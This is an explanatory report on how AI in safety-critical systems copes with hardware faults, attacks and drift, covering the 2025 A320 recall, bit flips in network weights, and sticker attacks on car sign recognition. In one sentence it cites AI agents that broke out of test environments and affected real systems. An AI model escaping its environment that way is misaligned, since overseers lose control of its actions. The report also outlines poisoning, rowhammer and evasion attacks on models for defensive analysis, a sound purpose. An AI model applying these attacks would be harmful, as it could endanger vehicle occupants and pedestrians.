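# AI in safety-critical systems: why its response to faults, attacks and drift is studied

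## Safety-critical systems, disturbances and the argument for resilience research

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can cause death, injury or other grave harm. Examples include heart pacemakers, aircraft flight controls, railway signals and the equipment that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Computers have run many of these systems for decades, but artificial intelligence (AI) adds components whose behaviour comes from patterns in training data rather than rules written by a programmer. Self-driving cars use such components to detect pedestrians, and some hospitals use them to spot patients who are developing a dangerous infection. These components tend to work well in conditions that resemble their training data, but memory chips fail, people tamper with inputs, and conditions change after training ends. Engineers, regulators and research funders therefore have to decide whether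 the resulting losses justify research into making AI systems resilient, and how much proof of safety each sector should demand before it allows AI to do a job.

### What counts as safety-critical, and how systems fail

Whether a system is safety-critical depends on the consequences of its failure, whatever technology it uses. Knight (2002), in *Safety Critical Systems*, counts substantial economic loss and extensive environmental damage alongside danger to human life. He includes telephone networks, which few people think of as deadly, because a long outage of the emergency number will injure or kill people. Another of his examples is the London ambulance service, which in October 1992 switched all at once from manual dispatch to a computer system that did not use AI. The system worked at first but almost stopped as demand rose during the day, and Knight sees good reason to think that deaths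 or injuries followed.

His definition also covers banks and financial networks. Financial losses are still weaker evidence about safety than deaths, because a company can earn back lost money, unlike a life.

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, which ordinary speech mixes up. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. For example, a neural network that labels images is a program with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. If a charged particle strikes the memory chip that stores them (the fault), a 0 can become a 1, which engineers call a bit flip, and one weight then has the wrong value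 (the error). The network may then label a pedestrian as empty road (the failure). A fault does not always lead to a failure. A fault that causes no error is dormant, and many errors never affect the output, perhaps because the damaged weight hardly matters for that image.

Avižienis and colleagues define safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences and reliability as the continuity of correct service. A train that halts whenever its computer detects an error is unreliable but may be quite safe. They add that a service can also fail because its specification did not adequately describe what the system should do. This is a difficulty for learned components, because nobody writes a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like, and the training examples have to serve in its place.

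### Faults, attacks and drift

A disturbance is anything that pushes a deployed AI system away from normal operation. *Resilience and Resilient Systems of Artificial Intelligence* (Moskalenko, Kharchenko et al., 2023) sorts disturbances into faults, attacks and drift.

Faults are defects or physical events in hardware or software. Some are permanent, such as a memory line that stays at 1 whatever the computer writes to it. Others are transient, such as a bit flip caused by radiation. Moskalenko and colleagues report that the vast majority of faults in modern digital hardware are transient. A car's reversing camera, for example, could miss a bollard because one number in its detection software has changed in memory.

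An attack is a deliberate change to inputs, training data, model or hardware, made to cause errors. In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the model f unchanged and looks for a small change ε to the input x, often too small for a person to notice, such that f(x + ε) differs from f(x). In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the training data or the learning process. Spammers use both kinds of attack. They misspell words that would trigger the filter, or mark large amounts of spam as legitimate so that the next version of the filter lets similar messages through. Attackers often do not need access to the model's internals, because an input that causes an error in one model frequently causes an error in another that does the same task.

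Drift is a change, after training, in the inputs that a model meets or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. Write P₀ for probabilities at training time and P₁ for probabilities at some later time, x for the input and y for the correct output. Covariate shift means that the inputs change while the relation holds:

P₀(x) ≠ P₁(x), and P₀(y|x) = P₁(y|x).

Concept drift means that the relation itself changes:

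P₀(y|x) ≠ P₁(y|x).

Suppose an ice-cream kiosk predicts its sales from the day's temperature. An unusually hot summer brings temperatures that the training data hardly covered, but the relationship between temperature and sales stays the same. This is covariate shift. Then a rival opens next door, and sales on a 25-degree day fall from two hundred cones to one hundred. This is concept drift. The two can happen together, and they call for different detectors. A monitor that compares new inputs with old ones can detect the hot summer but not the effect of the rival, which appears only in the sales figures. Moskalenko and colleagues point out that this kind of feedback does not always arrive quickly. The kiosk has its sales figures by evening, but the diagnosis needed to check a disease prediction may take months.

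Faults, attacks and drift can overlap. An attacker can flip bits on purpose with "rowhammer", a technique that reads one region of memory so rapidly that a cell in the neighbouring region changes, which makes the event both a fault and an attack. Attackers can also feed a system false data that imitates drift, and existing drift detectors cannot tell it from real drift. *Grand Challenges in Resilience* (Bagchi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2019) uses slightly different categories: natural failures, malicious failures and unexpected inputs. A single odd object on the road fits "unexpected inputs" better than "drift". Intent matters to a designer because radiation hits bits at random, whereas an attacker looks for the bit that does the most damage.

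### Robustness and resilience

Robustness is how well a system maintains its performance under a disturbance. Resilience is the broader ability to absorb a disturbance, degrade in a controlled way, recover and adapt. Moskalenko and colleagues object that several studies of "resilient" AI measure only robustness and ignore recovery. They describe resilience in four phases, taken from a 2012 US National Academy of Sciences report on natural disasters.

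In the first phase, preparation, the operator assesses risks, removes known weaknesses, installs detectors and arranges backups. During absorption, the system withstands the disturbance as far as it can. If it cannot withstand it fully, it should degrade gracefully by switching to a reduced but safe mode that its designers planned. For example, an image classifier that can no longer tell an ambulance from a van may still report "vehicle" with confidence. If its confidence is too low even for that, it can give no answer and leave the decision to a person. Recovery restores the lost performance. Adaptation changes the system, for instance by further training on new data, so that it handles the next disturbance better.

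*Towards Resilient Artificial Intelligence* (Eigner, Eresheim and colleagues, 2021) reaches a similar account from definitions by the US standards institute NIST, and usefully adds that recovery has to come within a time that suits the system's task. That may be weeks for a sales forecast but a fraction of a second for a braking system. *Trustworthy Edge AI* (Sen and Dasgupta, 2026) similarly distinguishes security, which tries to prevent compromise, from resilience, which keeps the system working when prevention has not fully succeeded.

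Moskalenko and colleagues also give formulas. Robustness is 1 minus the largest drop in performance. Their integral resilience score captures depth and duration together. With C(t) for performance at time t and T for the length of the control period,

R = ∫C(t)dt ÷ ∫C_normal(t)dt, both integrals running from 0 to T,

and where there are several disturbances the score is the mean over all of them. In words, R is average performance over the period relative to normal performance.

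Two hypothetical AI systems illustrate how responses to a disturbance can differ. Both normally perform at 0.95, measured for example as the share of correct decisions, until a disturbance hits them after day 10. System A falls to 0.65, stays there for ten days, then returns linearly to 0.95 over the next ten. System B falls only to 0.80 but never recovers.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
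| Robustness (1 minus largest drop) | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Performance summed over 30 days (normal: 28.5) | 9.5 + 6.5 + 8.0 = 24.0 | 9.5 + 16.0 = 25.5 |
| Score over 30 days | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Performance summed over 90 days (normal: 85.5) | 24.0 + 57.0 = 81.0 | 9.5 + 64.0 = 73.5 |
| Score over 90 days | 0.95 | 0.86 |

System B looks better than system A over a month but worse over a quarter. The order reverses at day 40, when B's steady shortfall of 0.15 a day has added up to 4.5, A's total loss. A resilience score is therefore nearly meaningless without its period. Moskalenko and colleagues sensibly base the period on the average interval between disturbances, but a system like B would still be weakened when the second disturbance arrived.

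A worse problem for safety is that the score counts all lost performance alike, however far performance drops. If 0.65 means that a vehicle misses more than one obstacle in three, ten days at that level can kill people, and good performance over the following two months does not offset those deaths. A safety engineer would want a minimum level below which the system stops or hands over control, as well as a good average.

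### Integrity levels and the limits of testing

A car's brakes need more scrutiny than its radio, even if the two share a computer. Engineers decide how much scrutiny each function needs by assigning it an integrity level, a grade based on the severity of the possible harm. The grade determines the required assurance, which is the evidence and argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Critical*, a reference page from the engineers' professional association IEEE, describes how severe consequences impose special requirements on how developers build and verify a system and what evidence they must produce before deployment. Industry calls its grades SIL, carmakers use ASIL and aircraft makers use DAL. Aviation also sets numerical failure targets.

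Avižienis and colleagues add that a specification should state how frequent and how severe failures may be, for named classes of fault and a given environment of use. Evidence from one environment may not hold in another, so developers also define an operational domain, the conditions under which a system is designed and permitted to work.

Testing is the obvious source of evidence about a system's safety, but the number of trials limits how low a failure rate it can establish. Suppose that each trial fails independently with probability p. Then N trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)^N. The largest p that still leaves a 5 percent chance of no failures solves (1 − p)^N = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, that p is close to 3/N. This 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is known as the rule of three. Medical researchers use it for side effects. If none of 300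 patients has a certain reaction, the true rate may still be as high as 1 in 100. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to pooling the results of medical studies, warns against reading zero events as proof of safety and raises the question of how thoroughly researchers looked for them.

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, calculates that 29, 299 and 2,995 trials without a failure bound the failure rate below 0.10, 0.01 and 0.001 respectively. Each tenfold reduction in that bound requires about ten times as many trials. Many AI tests are far smaller. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines tests in which evaluators try to provoke harmful outputs from a model. It calculates that a model with a true harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would have a 73 percent chance of completing a set of 313 prompts without producing a harmful output.

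Knight states that testing cannot verify systems in the "ultra-dependable" range that serious safety functions need. By the rule of three, a target of one failure in ten million hours would take about thirty million failure-free hours to demonstrate, or more than 3,000 years of continuous running. Knight also describes the computerised protection system of the Sizewell B reactor in Britain, which used conventional software and no AI. Its target was more modest, at no more than one failure in 10,000 demands, which would take about 30,000 failure-free trials to demonstrate. The rule only works if testers can recognise a failure, but in one round of testing the system passed 48 percent of its test cases, and for many of the rest nobody could determine whether it had passed.

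It also assumes independent trials, an assumption that everyday data can easily violate. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives the example of invoices that share one supplier's template. A program that reads the first correctly will probably read the next thousand correctly too, so a thousand successes are closer to one piece of evidence than to a thousand. A self-driving car's test miles may also not be independent if they are all on the same few streets.

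The most important assumption here is that the trials take place under the conditions of actual use, and a disturbance changes those conditions. Three thousand clean trials in summer light bound the failure rate in summer light, but that bound does not apply in snow. More refined statistical methods have the same limitation. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) bounds the probability of meeting a type of failure that testing has not yet found. One of the bounds it compares relies on how many failure types have appeared exactly once, because many such types suggest that others remain unseen. The paper checks its bounds in 1,000 simulated evaluations of 3,000 draws each from a set of 4,961 recorded sessions. All the draws come from the same population as the target, so the simulations cannot show what happens when the population changes.

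### The argument in four premises

The case for funding resilience research on safety-critical AI has four premises:

1. AI systems in use meet disturbances.
2. Tests on data like the training data do not reveal how the systems respond.
3. The resulting harm can be large or irreversible.
4. Research into resilience reduces that harm at an acceptable cost.

The least controversial of these premises is that disturbances happen, though how often they happen is much less clear. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) opens with recent AI failures: a Deloitte report for the Australian government that cited nonexistent references, an Air Canada chatbot that misinformed customers about bereavement fares, and AI agents that broke out of their test environments and affected real systems. The report and the chatbot are poor evidence for this premise, because the account describes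 failures in ordinary use, with no sign of a fault, an attack or drift. Pan and colleagues also decline to calculate failure rates from incident stories, since these rarely include how much the system was used. For example, a count of robotaxi crashes doesn't give a crash rate without the number of miles driven.

Eigner and colleagues point out that accuracy measures a model's performance on chosen test data, not its performance under attack or in later years. Pan and colleagues hold that evidence for a system's reliability stays valid only while its operating conditions remain materially the same. Developers can go beyond ordinary tests by deliberately flipping bits, attacking their own models and simulating bad weather. This narrows the argument for resilience research but does not refute it, because such tests are a large part of that research and cover only the disturbances that somebody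 thought of.

The premise about harm depends on how one weighs rare catastrophes. Pan and colleagues measure risk simply, as the probability of a violation times its average severity, and note that most failures of AI agents are harmless while a few are disastrous. A long record of harmless failures can therefore make the average look small. *R-BED* rejects averaging for the worst cases, holding that a small expected value never makes an irreversible harm acceptable. Few industries follow such a strict rule, and a society that did could hardly allow cars. But a funder who accepts even a weak version of it will pay to prevent disasters that have not happened yet. Accidents in systems without AI are also relevant to this premise because they show how much harm a disturbance can do, though they cannot show that a learned model would respond in the same way.

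Cost is where the argument is most exposed. Moskalenko and colleagues use the term "affordable resilience" for a balance between the price of protection and its benefits, and they cite work that picks the design g with the highest value of

w·J(g) + (1 − w)·R(g),

where J is performance in normal conditions, R is the resilience score and w is the weight on normal performance. Nothing in the mathematics says what w should be. Protections can also work against each other. Moskalenko and colleagues cite one result in which adversarial training, the practice of training a model on deliberately altered inputs, made it more robust to noisy data and less tolerant of hardware faults, and another in which a method for coping with drift left models easier to attack. Proof is expensive too. In the basic formula they give for estimating the probability of inadequate resilience, the number of tests grows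 with the inverse square of the permitted error. An estimate ten times as precise therefore takes a hundred times as many tests, and each test has to follow the system through damage and recovery. A refinement needs fewer when the answer is clear-cut.

Operators also have cheaper alternatives to resilience. They can keep AI out of the function, restrict it to a narrow operational domain, or add a simple conventional device that stops the machine when something looks wrong. A bad accident is enough to support the premise about harm, but it supports the premise about cost only if better absorption or faster recovery would have prevented or shortened it, and none of these simpler measures would have dealt with it for less.

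## Memory errors: the 2025 Airbus A320 recall and bit-flip tests on neural networks

A suspected memory error grounded thousands of Airbus A320s in November 2025. The flight computer involved contains no AI, but the case provides figures for the harm and disruption that one corrupted value may cause. The repair was cheap, which is relevant to whether such faults need new research.

### JetBlue flight 1230 and the grounding of the A320

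On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in clear, smooth air when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026), a copy of the US accident investigators' preliminary findings, puts the loss of altitude at about 100 feet. Of the 124 people on board, 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. The investigation was still open when the findings came out in January 2026. According to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the BEA, the French investigators, the dive lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and it probably happened during a switch between two computers called ELACs.

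An ELAC, or elevator aileron computer, moves the hinged surfaces on the tail and wings that pitch the nose up or down and roll the aircraft from side to side. It runs conventional software that programmers wrote line by line. JetBlue's fault report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, identified the second of the aircraft's two ELACs as the cause, and mechanics replaced it.

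Four weeks later, on 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation may corrupt data that the flight controls depend on. Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission A27N022-25* (2025), a notice sent to airlines the same day, identified the weakness in only one version of the software, L104, on one type of ELAC. Earlier versions did not have it, so the remedy was to reinstall the previous one, L103+. The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, made this compulsory in its *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025). After 29 November, an affected aircraft could not fly until mechanics had done the work, except for up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop. EASA acted because, in the worst case it foresaw, the elevators could move violently enough to overload the aircraft's structure.

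The recall potentially affected about 6,000 aircraft, and by 1 December Airbus had fewer than 100 left to modify. Gulf Today's *Airbus A320 recall disrupts Asian travel as carriers scramble to patch software* (2025) reports that the order reached 350 operators and that the Colombian airline Avianca, with more than 70 percent of its fleet affected, stopped selling tickets for travel up to 8 December. In Japan, airlines cancelled 95 flights on the first Saturday, 65 of them by ANA, the country's largest carrier, according to Oman Observer's *Airbus A320 recall disrupts Asian carriers*. Gulf Today reports that these cancellations affected 13,500 travellers.

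The repair cost little. The US version of the order, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), estimates three hours of work and $255 in labour for each of about 550 affected aircraft on the US register. The total is $140,250, excluding parts, whose price is unknown. Most of the loss came from grounding aircraft during a busy travel weekend.

In July 2026 EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency order. The new directive keeps the ban on L104, lets airlines install approved versions besides L103+, and requires some changes to flight manuals.

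### What remains uncertain about the cause

Nobody has shown that a particle struck the computer on flight 1230. Airbus reached the radiation explanation by testing several scenarios on a simulator connected to real aircraft parts and ruling out all the others, according to *Single Event Upset*, an article by SIDC, a Belgian centre that monitors the Sun. The July 2026 directive still calls the ELAC malfunction only a "possible contributing factor".

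The source of any radiation is also in doubt. Airbus blames solar flares in its notice to airlines, but SIDC notes that no burst of high-energy protons from the Sun was under way on 30 October. It considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system more plausible. The difference matters somewhat to a designer, because an airline could in principle avoid flying through a solar storm, but cosmic rays arrive all the time.

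EASA traces the susceptibility to the software update, but that does not explain what the update got wrong. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall*, Daniels (2025) guesses that L104 introduced a new function and failed to protect the data it needed. He draws on his work on the landing-gear system of the larger Airbus A380, whose software kept three copies of critical data, one with every bit inverted. If radiation corrupted one copy, the software could restore it from the others. Ladkin (2025), a safety specialist writing in the same discussion, considered whether L104 might act on a condition in memory that corruption can reproduce, or whether the hardware sold with it might be more sensitive to radiation. Airbus's instructions are evidence for the software explanation, because on many aircraft mechanics only had to load L103+ onto the same computer.

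If Daniels is right, the recall is mostly a lesson about software updates. Thousands of aircraft had flown safely with the older software, but that record was no evidence that the new function was safe. FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* describes the update itself as a defence against loss of control in flight.

An earlier accident that looked similar is a reason for caution about the cause. In 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330, whose flight computers also used no AI, pitched down over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. According to SIDC, Australian investigators thought a radiation-induced bit flip was extremely unlikely. They blamed false spikes in the data from one sensor unit, combined with flight software that could mistake two such spikes for a real change in the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air.

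Bit flips in aircraft memory are probably common. SIDC cites an estimate of around 60 errors per hour per gigabyte at the peak of a solar storm on 11 and 12 November 2025, when radiation at cruising altitude rose to nearly ten times its usual level. If errors rise in proportion to radiation, an ordinary flight has about six per hour per gigabyte. A hypothetical flight computer with one megabyte of memory would then have a flip about once every 170 hours, and 6,000 such aircraft in flight would have about 36 flips per hour in total. Aircraft pitch down unexpectedly far less often than that, so existing protections must absorb nearly all of the flips.

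The recall is good evidence that a fault can threaten many lives, but weaker evidence that new research is needed. Daniels notes that US and European regulators have long required protection against bit flips caused by radiation, with methods such as check codes and storing three copies of the data. Applying a known method to one more piece of data would probably have prevented the problem.

### What a flipped bit does to a neural network

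A neural network may hold millions of weights, and computers often store each one as a 16-bit floating-point number. One bit gives the sign s, five give the exponent e and ten give the fraction f. For ordinary values the number is

(−1)^s × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + f/1024).

The weight 0.5 has s = 0, e = 14 (01110 in binary) and f = 0. Flipping the top exponent bit changes e to 30 (11110) and the weight to 2^15 = 32,768. Flipping any other bit changes the weight far less.

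| Bit that flips | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|
| Last fraction bit | 0.5005 |
| First fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 0.002 |
| Top exponent bit | 32,768 |

Most weights in a trained network lie between −1 and 1, where the top exponent bit is 0. Flipping that bit multiplies an ordinary value in this range by 65,536. It turns a weight of exactly 1 into infinity, and a weight of 1.5 into a code that means "not a number". Any sum that includes this code also becomes "not a number".

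Whether the damaged weight changes the network's answer depends on the input it is multiplied by. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results. With an input of 0.1, the original weight of 0.5 adds 0.05 to the sum, while the damaged weight adds about 3,277, which will usually outweigh all the other terms. With an input of 0, both weights add nothing, so the same damaged network may classify one photograph correctly and get the next one absurdly wrong.

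A particle strike is over in an instant, but a corrupted weight stays in memory until software corrects or reloads it. In a car whose camera takes 30 images a second, a flip in a temporary result may spoil one image, while a flip in a stored weight can make the detector miss the same pedestrian in every image.

The choice of number format can limit the damage with few drawbacks. For example, a network can store weights as 8-bit whole numbers from −128 to 127, each standing for that many 128ths. The weight 0.5 is then stored as 64, and the worst single flip turns it into −64, or −0.5. That is a bad error, but it cannot dominate a sum the way 32,768 does. Designers can also clip any intermediate result that lies far outside the range seen in training.

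Each 16-bit weight has only one top exponent bit, so a random flip usually misses it, but an attacker can aim for it. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated the first rowhammer attack on the memory of NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs). Most large neural networks run on GPUs. The bit flips reduced the accuracy of machine-learning models by up to 80 percent. The researchers, who reported the attack to NVIDIA, showed in a laboratory that such damage is possible. They did not estimate how often anyone will attempt it on a vehicle or a medical device.

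### Silent errors in large computing fleets

Processors, as well as memory, can corrupt numbers. A worn or slightly defective processor may produce a wrong result without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Operators of large computing fleets have the best chance of noticing it, because they have thousands of machines doing comparable work.

*Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), a paper on how computers save data, collects real-world figures on data corruption from several organisations. Meta, the owner of Facebook, found silent corruption in about 1 in 1,000 of its machines. A large AI training run can be expected to have such an event every one or two weeks. In an older study, CERN, the European physics laboratory, wrote about 97 petabytes of data to 3,000 computers over six months and found 128 megabytes permanently corrupted, about one byte in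 750 million.

An average error rate can mislead because errors may be concentrated in a few machines. If the computers in a million cars were affected in the same proportion as Meta's machines, about a thousand cars would have a computer prone to silent errors. Those cars might miscalculate repeatedly while the rest never did.

Researchers can study the same errors faster by injecting faults. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated a GPU at the level of its logic gates, the tiny circuits that carry out each operation. The simulations ran a set of small test programs and took more than three million hours of simulator time. Some faults turned results into infinities, zeros or "not a number" codes. When a fault flipped bits in a result, it usually flipped more than one. Many tests of neural networks flip only one random bit, so they don't reproduce real processor faults that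 change several bits of a result at once.

Faults can also damage a network during training. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) injected faults into the training of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It found that a fault in one place can substantially corrupt training, and that the effect depends on which bit and which stage of the calculation the fault hits. Developers have a chance to catch this damage by testing the finished model before anyone relies on it.

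None of these experiments measures how often a random fault makes a car's vision system miss a person. That requires fault-injection or particle-beam tests on the actual driving model and chip that also measure the effect on the vehicle's braking.

### Measured error rates and the target for cars

Carmakers work to ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. It grades functions from ASIL A to ASIL D, the highest level. For ASIL D, engineers commonly quote a limit of 10 dangerous failures from random hardware faults per billion hours of operation. At that limit, failures would average one per 100 million hours, which is more than 11,000 years of continuous driving for a single car.

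*Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* also reports that Meta's training of its Llama 3 language model on 16,384 GPUs suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about 20,000 per billion GPU-hours. If silent corruption occurs once every one or two weeks in a run of the same size, its rate is between about 180 and 360 events per billion GPU-hours.

| Measurement | Events per billion hours | Multiple of the ASIL D limit |
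|---|---|---|
| Aircraft memory at the peak of the November 2025 storm, per gigabyte | 60 billion | 6 billion |
| Interruptions of Llama 3 training, per GPU | about 20,000 | about 2,000 |
| Silent corruption in training, per GPU, assuming 16,384 GPUs | about 180 to 360 | about 18 to 36 |

These multiples look alarming, but they compare unlike things. The limit counts dangerous failures of a vehicle function, whereas the measurements count errors or interruptions of any kind. Llama 3's interruptions were also noticed at once, and a car that notices a fault can often stop safely. If q is the share of errors that end in a dangerous failure, then

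dangerous failures per hour = errors per hour × q.

A system with 360 silent errors per billion hours would stay within the limit if fewer than 1 in 36 led to a dangerous failure. That may be achievable, but a vehicle usually contains several chips, and the limit covers all the hardware involved in the function.

The margin is much worse for unprotected memory. Radiation is far weaker at ground level than at cruising altitude, and error rates vary widely between types of memory. If a car's memory had one-millionth of the storm rate, a gigabyte would still have 60,000 flips per billion hours, and no more than 1 in 6,000 could be allowed to be dangerous. Even if only flips in the top exponent bit of a 16-bit weight mattered, fewer than 1 in 375 of those could be allowed to cause a dangerous failure. A manufacturer would struggle to prove this for a pedestrian detector by testing alone, so it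 will normally protect the memory.

The strictest target, ASIL D, may not apply to the neural network. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues, 2026) describes vehicles in which braking and steering are ASIL D but the software that interprets camera images is only ASIL B. ISO 26262 covers a detector that misses a pedestrian because of a flipped bit, but a miss caused by confusing light falls under a separate standard, ISO 21448. A car can therefore meet the hardware target comfortably and still be unsafe.

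### What error-correcting memory and redundancy catch

Error-correcting memory and duplicate computers are long-established protections, and they largely solve the problem of random bit flips in stored weights.

Error-correcting memory adds check bits to each block of data, chosen so that the pattern of failed checks identifies which bit has flipped. Locating one wrong bit among 64 data bits and r check bits requires 2^r to be at least 64 + r + 1, so r must be at least 7. With an eighth check bit, the code can also detect two flips, but not repair them. These 8 bits for every 64 add 12.5 percent more storage, and the checks take some time and energy. Keeping three full copies, as in Daniels's landing gear, requires 200 percent more storage, which is reasonable for a few critical values but takes a lot of memory for millions of weights.

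This protection is very strong against independent flips. One gigabyte contains 125 million blocks of 64 bits, so if two random flips occur before the memory corrects the first, the chance that they fall in the same block is about 1 in 125 million. A single particle can flip bits in several neighbouring cells, but manufacturers can assign them to different blocks.

Deliberate flips do not follow these odds. *GPUThor* (2026) notes that error correction was enough to stop four earlier rowhammer attacks on GPUs, including GPUHammer, because they flipped only tens of bits in each memory bank. It describes a stronger attack on GPUs with error correction. When three or more bits change in one block, an ordinary error-correcting code may miss the damage or "correct" the wrong bit. Error correction still helps against attackers, but a safety case should no longer treat it as sufficient by itself.

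Error-correcting memory also doesn't catch wrong calculations. If a processor calculates that 2 + 2 is 5, the memory stores the 5 with valid check bits. Engineers catch such errors by running two processor cores in lockstep, so that both carry out the same instructions while a circuit compares their results. Andreasyan and colleagues cite a processor with both lockstep cores and error-correcting memory that gained ASIL D certification in 2025, so carmakers can already use this technology.

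Lockstep needs a second core for every protected one, and a disagreement between the two is not enough to identify the faulty one. Adding a third core could allow the two working cores to outvote it. For a large neural network, doing every calculation twice also doubles the computing power needed. Andreasyan and colleagues argue that in cars, most of the cost comes from engineering work, such as fault-injection campaigns, safety documents and recertification after software updates, rather than from hardware. They present a model of these costs but no measurements.

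Software checks may catch many errors with fewer resources. *TrainSDC* (2026) tested a method that recalculates one part of a language model and checks for abnormal growth in its internal signals. Two small models were each given 1,209 faults, with each fault corrupting 10, 1,000 or 100,000 numbers. The checks caught 71 percent of the faults in one model and 63 percent in the other. They caught only 41 to 43 percent of the smallest faults, compared with 78 to 86 percent of the largest. They raised one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps.

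That is a good result for training, where a false alarm only means repeating a step. Neither rate would be acceptable in a car that stopped at every alarm. At 30 images a second, a false-alarm rate of one in 1,628 would produce a false alarm about every 54 seconds, and the checks would still miss around a third of the faults. The method was not built for driving, and a version for vehicles would need far fewer false alarms and better detection.

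Duplicate computers are also vulnerable to mistakes in shared software, which remove protection from every copy at once. The A320's two ELACs protect each other against a random particle, since the same particle is unlikely to upset both. But they ran the same software, and Airbus had mechanics change it on both. The dive on flight 1230 probably occurred during the switch between the computers, so the backup may have taken over too late to prevent 22 injuries, even though it worked.

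More research on random flips in stored weights would therefore do little to help a carmaker that already uses error-correcting memory. The case is stronger for low-overhead ways to detect wrong calculations, defences against deliberate flips, and a tested way for the vehicle to keep control during the second or two after an alarm.

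## Altered traffic signs: how far laboratory attacks carry over to real vehicles

An attacker needs access to a car's computer to flip chosen bits in its memory, but anyone can reach a road sign. Researchers have used a few stickers to make an image classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. This is a form of evasion attack, and researchers call the altered inputs adversarial examples. The case for studying these attacks depends on how well they work against real vehicles and whether anyone would choose them over simpler sabotage.

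### Why a small change can alter a classifier's answer

The simplest image classifier is linear. It multiplies the brightness x of each pixel by a weight w, adds up the results together with a constant b, and answers "stop sign" if the score is above zero:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 255, every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and a photograph of a stop sign scores 150. An attacker darkens each pixel with a positive weight by 2 and brightens each pixel with a negative weight by 2. Each change lowers the score by only 0.02, but together the 10,000 changes lower it by 200, to −50. The answer is no longer "stop sign", although a person would hardly notice a change of less than 1 percent in brightness.

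Random noise of the same size has little effect because the increases and decreases it causes in the score mostly cancel. It typically moves the score by about 0.02 × √10,000, or 2. With weights of equal size, the aligned change moves the score √n times as far as random noise does, so the gap widens as images get larger. A classifier can therefore work well on thousands of grainy photographs and still fail on an image altered with one chosen pattern.

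Neural networks often behave almost linearly over small changes to their input. The gradient lists how strongly the score responds to each pixel, and in a linear model it is the list of weights. An attacker with a copy of the network can calculate the gradient, while one without a copy can design the change on a similar network and hope that it also works on the target.

Faintly changing every pixel doesn't work on a road, because an attacker can't change the sky behind the sign. But larger changes to fewer pixels can have the same effect. Changing 500 pixels, or 5 percent of the image, by 40 levels each also shifts the score by 200. A sticker works this way, but it has to keep working as the distance, angle and light change.

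### From stickers in 2018 to cars on sale

Eykholt and co-authors (2018) ran the best-known experiment, using a method called RP2. According to a news report from the time in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, stickers and spray paint made a neural network read a stop sign as a speed limit sign 100 percent of the time. DARPA (2019), the US military's research agency, later overstated the result by writing that the fooled software was "used by a self-driving car", but the experiment tested no commercial system.

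*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving, and claims to be the first success of its kind. A result from one system is limited evidence about others.

The best evidence on ordinary cars comes from Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They tested four of these five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they do not say which four, and call them C1 to C4. C1 and C2 recognise stop signs, while C2, C3 and C4 recognise speed limits.

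The team reproduced three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, which use stickers to hide a sign from a detector. They designed each attack on two research models and tried it on all five functions, giving 30 combinations. A driver approached each sign three times at 5 miles per hour, on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it.

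All the cars recognised unaltered signs every time. Of the 30 combinations, 28 never succeeded. The other two worked in all three runs, and both hid the stop sign from C2. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6 percent for transfer between models.

With only three runs per combination, an attack that failed every time may still have a true success rate of up to 63 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The slow approach probably also favoured the cars. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres at 5 miles per hour but less than four at 30, which gives its camera fewer chances to capture the sign. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 percent of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. This seems high, because the estimate includes all sales by all five brands, although they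 tested only one model from each of four of them.

### Why remembering a sign changes the result

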